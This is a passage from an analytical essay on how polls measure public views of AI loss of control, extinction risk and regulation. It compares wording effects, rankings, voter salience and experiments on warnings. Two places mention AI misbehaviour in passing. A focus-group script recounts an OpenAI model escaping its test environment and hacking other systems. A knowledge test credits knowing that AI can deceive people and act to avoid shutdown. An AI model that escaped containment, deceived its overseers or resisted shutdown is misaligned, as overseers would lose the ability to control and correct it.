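On that reading the answers are consistent, because a person who gave each of two incompatible outcomes a 40% chance might call both somewhat likely. Android Central gives only the combined totals for "very" and "somewhat" likely. Separate figures would help test this reading, because people who called both statements very likely must have meant more than that each was possible.

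The 63% therefore shows that most respondents took the idea of uncontrollable AI seriously, but not that most expected it to happen. Question order may also have influenced the answers. In the Yahoo/YouGov topline, 50 other questions come before this one, 19 of them about AI content and chatbots. In answer to one of those, 56% said they had at first thought something made by AI was real.

Some respondents to the poll also distinguished between losing control of AI and extinction. 63% called uncontrollable AI likely and 53% called the destruction of humanity likely, so about 10% or more must have called the first likely but not the second. Extinction questions can give even lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a 2026 poll in which 27% of registered voters called extinction likely.

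### Agreeing with a statement

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters several differently worded questions about holding back more powerful AI. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans before demonstrating that they can control it. 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory guardrails. The description of the ban was almost the same both times, so most of the 42-point difference must come from the alternative offered.

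An agree/disagree question offers no alternative, and the institute's three statements about control don't mention any drawbacks. Its poll also presented eight proposals with arguments from supporters and opponents, and each received between 55% and 71% support. Support was lowest for shared international safety standards, although "loss of human control" was among the reasons given in favour. The proposals differ from the three statements in substance, so the missing counterarguments may explain only part of the gap between the two sets of results.

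The tendency to agree with any statement matters less here, because majorities this large would remain even if many answers were false. Agree/disagree questions also do not always produce the highest figure. In the institute's 2023 poll, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 72% preferred slowing down when asked to choose between that and faster development.

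A bigger problem is that the meaning of the statements is unclear. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that its off-switch item "did not specify a mechanism". Its report describes several possibilities, including controlling access to specialised chips, withdrawing access to a model and cutting the power to a data centre. Respondents may have imagined any of these, or a button. Someone who thinks AI will never resist control can also favour an off switch as a precaution.

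In the same sample, 84% agreed with the two-part statement about Congress, but only 56% were more concerned than excited about AI. At least 28% therefore agreed with the statement without being mainly concerned.

The institute defends its findings by saying that its forced-choice questions gave similar results. In all six that it highlights, more voters chose the option with required safeguards. The margin was 78% to 8% when the alternative was no regulation. Acquiescence cannot produce this result, because respondents have to reject one option to choose the other. This is good evidence that most voters want rules for advanced AI, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because the guardrails were meant to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons as well as from evading human control. The item also mentioned no drawback of guardrails, such as slower innovation.

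Reuters and Ipsos used milder statements in May 2023. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) reported that 32% of Evangelical Christians and 24% of other respondents "strongly" agreed that AI threatened humanity. The 61% who agreed overall agreed only that AI's effects could put humankind's future at risk. In the same poll, 67% expected AI to have consequences that people ultimately could not control. A technology can have such consequences even when every machine does what its operators want. Cars, for example, changed cities in ways that nobody controlled, even though drivers could still stop them.

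### Ranking AI against other threats

Rankings produce the lowest figures because each respondent can choose only one or a few threats. Someone who sees a 25% chance of extinction from nuclear war and a 20% chance from AI will name nuclear war, and so would not have been among the 4% who named AI in Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023. In YouGov's poll that month, AI ranked seventh of nine threats even though 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to end the human race.

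The same contrast appeared before ChatGPT. According to AI Impacts, 50% of Americans agreed in a 2017 Morning Consult poll that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In GovAI's survey a year later, AI came near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks. Many people apparently accept that AI is the greatest threat when a pollster suggests it, but rank other threats higher when they see a list.

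The 9% from Rethink Priorities' open question in Britain is more than twice the American 4%, but British respondents could give three answers instead of one.

Some people compare AI with other risks even when a pollster asks only about AI. In Public First's 2023 poll, 53% of respondents who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% said this was because something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy human civilisation. This was the most common reason given.

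## What respondents mean and how much it matters to them

Most polls on whether AI threatens human survival don't specify if the danger is loss of control or misuse. In two American polls from September 2026 that covered autonomous AI and misuse separately, respondents were more worried about misuse.

### Which danger people have in mind

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which can act without a person directing each step. The 73% figure is therefore larger than the share who mainly fear loss of control, because at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not name autonomous AI as the greater worry.

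The 33% does not measure that fear well either, because people who feared both dangers had to pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports separate answers for each danger. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm.

Respondents may not distinguish sharply between the dangers of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, in which people rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The risk of AI systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason for 66%, as was the potential extinction of humanity, and 65% said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology. But AI can give its creators that power only if they keep control of it. The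 near-identical figures suggest general unease about superhuman AI more than a considered view of how it might go wrong.

In a smaller American study from October 2025, 403 people recruited online read descriptions of 16 concerns in random order and rated each one. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all forms of misuse, ranked highest. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, but that gap means little because the concerns ranked fourth to fifteenth all scored about the same. The description of ceding control also used advertising and video recommendations as examples, which are closer to gradual dependence than to a system that nobody can stop.

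Open-ended questions show what people think of without a list. In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 members of Pew's probability panel to rate AI's risks for society. The 57% who rated them high or very high then explained why in their own words:

| Reason for rating the risks as high | Share of those respondents |
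|---|---|
| Erosion of human skills and connections | 27% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% |
| People's ability to control AI | 17% |
| Crime and other nefarious uses | 11% |

The 17% who mentioned control are about one in ten of all adults. Some of them meant control by governments. One man wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which could be true even if every system obeyed its owner. Respondents mentioned control more often than nefarious use, the reverse of Quinnipiac's result. But Pew counted misinformation separately, and people spread much of that on purpose.

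The word "safe" is just as ambiguous. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reason they gave in their own words was inaccuracy.

### Control over one's own life

Americans who say they want more control over AI may not be thinking of AI escaping human control. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues found that 61% wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Someone might want more control because a phone company has replaced its staff with a chatbot. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks.

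At work, control can mean ownership or bargaining power. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes research in which 86% of business owners and senior executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they used should be a priority for their business. It also describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting control from workers to employers.

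*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stayed under human control. This question is closer to the subject of loss of control, but it measures what people want from government rather than whether they expect control to fail.

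### How much it matters to voters

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction name it as a top political issue. Jain describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who named AI must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs.

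The article's headline, that the 25% "don't care", overstates the result. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay rent or medical bills may also care about a danger that seems years away. But the result does show that AI has low salience. If a candidate campaigned on the risk of extinction, many voters would accept that the risk is real, but few would rank it above their other concerns.

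When voters have to choose, they also tend to worry more about nearer dangers. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that voters were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about AI getting out of human control. The article gives no percentages, so the difference could be small. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately and considered protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control.

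An issue with low salience can quickly become important to voters. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Jain compared AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that voters opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they did not show how much ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so.

### Do warnings change people's minds?

In experiments, warnings about extinction raise concern, at least briefly. Critics have long argued that these warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its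 benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how large their impact would be.

The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential risks. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values correct for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

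| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
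| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made respondents rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result that suggests distraction is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm in Study 2. This fall did not recur in Study 3, where the unadjusted p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. The paper's title is therefore a fair summary of how individuals responded, although the results are less uniform than it suggests.

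These experiments cannot show whether warnings divert money or government attention. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the findings are evidence against the claim that warnings distract individuals, but leave this question open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and finds the distraction argument "largely unsupported", partly because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

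Longer warnings can have a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles. The 97 who read about catastrophic risks changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks". This wording made little or no difference, which suggests that a warning's content matters more than whether it makes AI sound human.

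Newcomers to the subject may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people at the Harvard event raised their average estimate of the risk from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Nate Soares, who gave the talk and argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, was one of the survey's two authors. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker.

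A real incident may persuade people who aren't persuaded by warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard arguments for AI safety rules. In the first round, warnings from AI company leaders convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face's. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many mentioned films such as *The Terminator*. However, the script itself brought up science fiction, and Engagious also changed other arguments, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

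All these studies measured reactions soon after people read or heard the message. None of them shows that the change lasted.

### Do the polls give governments a mandate?

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes the Bryson Gillette results as "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to proceed cautiously. Its main evidence is that 64% of adults wanted superhuman AI held back until it was proven safe and controllable, or never built. That figure combines two positions. According to Bryson Gillette, 30% said "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI after such proof. The two groups agree on what should happen now but would disagree if a company produced convincing evidence of safety.

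Sceptics reply that people often form an opinion on an unfamiliar subject only when a pollster asks for one, so the question partly shapes the answer. Bryson Gillette's respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both enormous potential benefits and extreme risks. It also said that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but it didn't mention researchers who disagree. Without a description, though, many people would have had to guess what "superhuman AI" meant.

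The answers on policy support the sceptics. About 73% of respondents favoured regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulating it like software was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. At least a third of respondents must therefore have supported both kinds of regulation, although these would probably require very different laws.

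Polls that mention a drawback of regulation give better evidence of a settled preference. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

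Lack of knowledge about AI does not easily explain this caution either. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 72% of people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49% of low scorers. Part of that gap may come from the test, which gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. And among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

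A stronger reply to the sceptics is that people can have a legitimate view on how much risk to accept without being able to estimate the risk themselves. Someone who cannot calculate a dam's chance of collapse can still reasonably want engineers to inspect it before anyone lives below it. Experts know more about the chance of collapse, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should live with. Voters would still need to know roughly how large the risk is and what they would have to give up to avoid it, because many would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster but reject a one-in-ten chance. Pollsters ask whether AI should be proven safe, but seldom ask how safe it would have to be.

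### What worry says about probability, laws and the actual risk

How worried people are about an outcome does not show how likely they think it is, because worry also reflects how bad the outcome would be. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, while only 27% in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely. The polls differ in date, population and wording, but the gap is large. Participants in Study 3 by Hoes and Gilardi rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones but similar in impact. Quinnipiac's result does support the weaker claim that most Americans think the danger is serious enough to worry about.

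Worry about AI also doesn't necessarily mean support for a particular law. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 43% of Americans were therefore concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop. Engagious found that focus group participants backed six specific safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and that conservatives liked the specific policies better than "more regulation" in general. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to European Union rules, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. The American polls are evidence that people generally want safety requirements, even if they slow development, but do not establish which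 law people would choose.

Public belief is also poor evidence of how large the risk is. Most people have no independent information about whether future AI can be controlled, and many rely on the same news reports and films, so their similar opinions are not separate pieces of evidence. In the experiments, five headlines changed people's ratings of AI's capabilities. Experts disagree about the risk too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps on catastrophic risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. Polling the public cannot settle that disagreement, though it can help a government judge whether voters would accept the drawbacks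 of reducing the risk.
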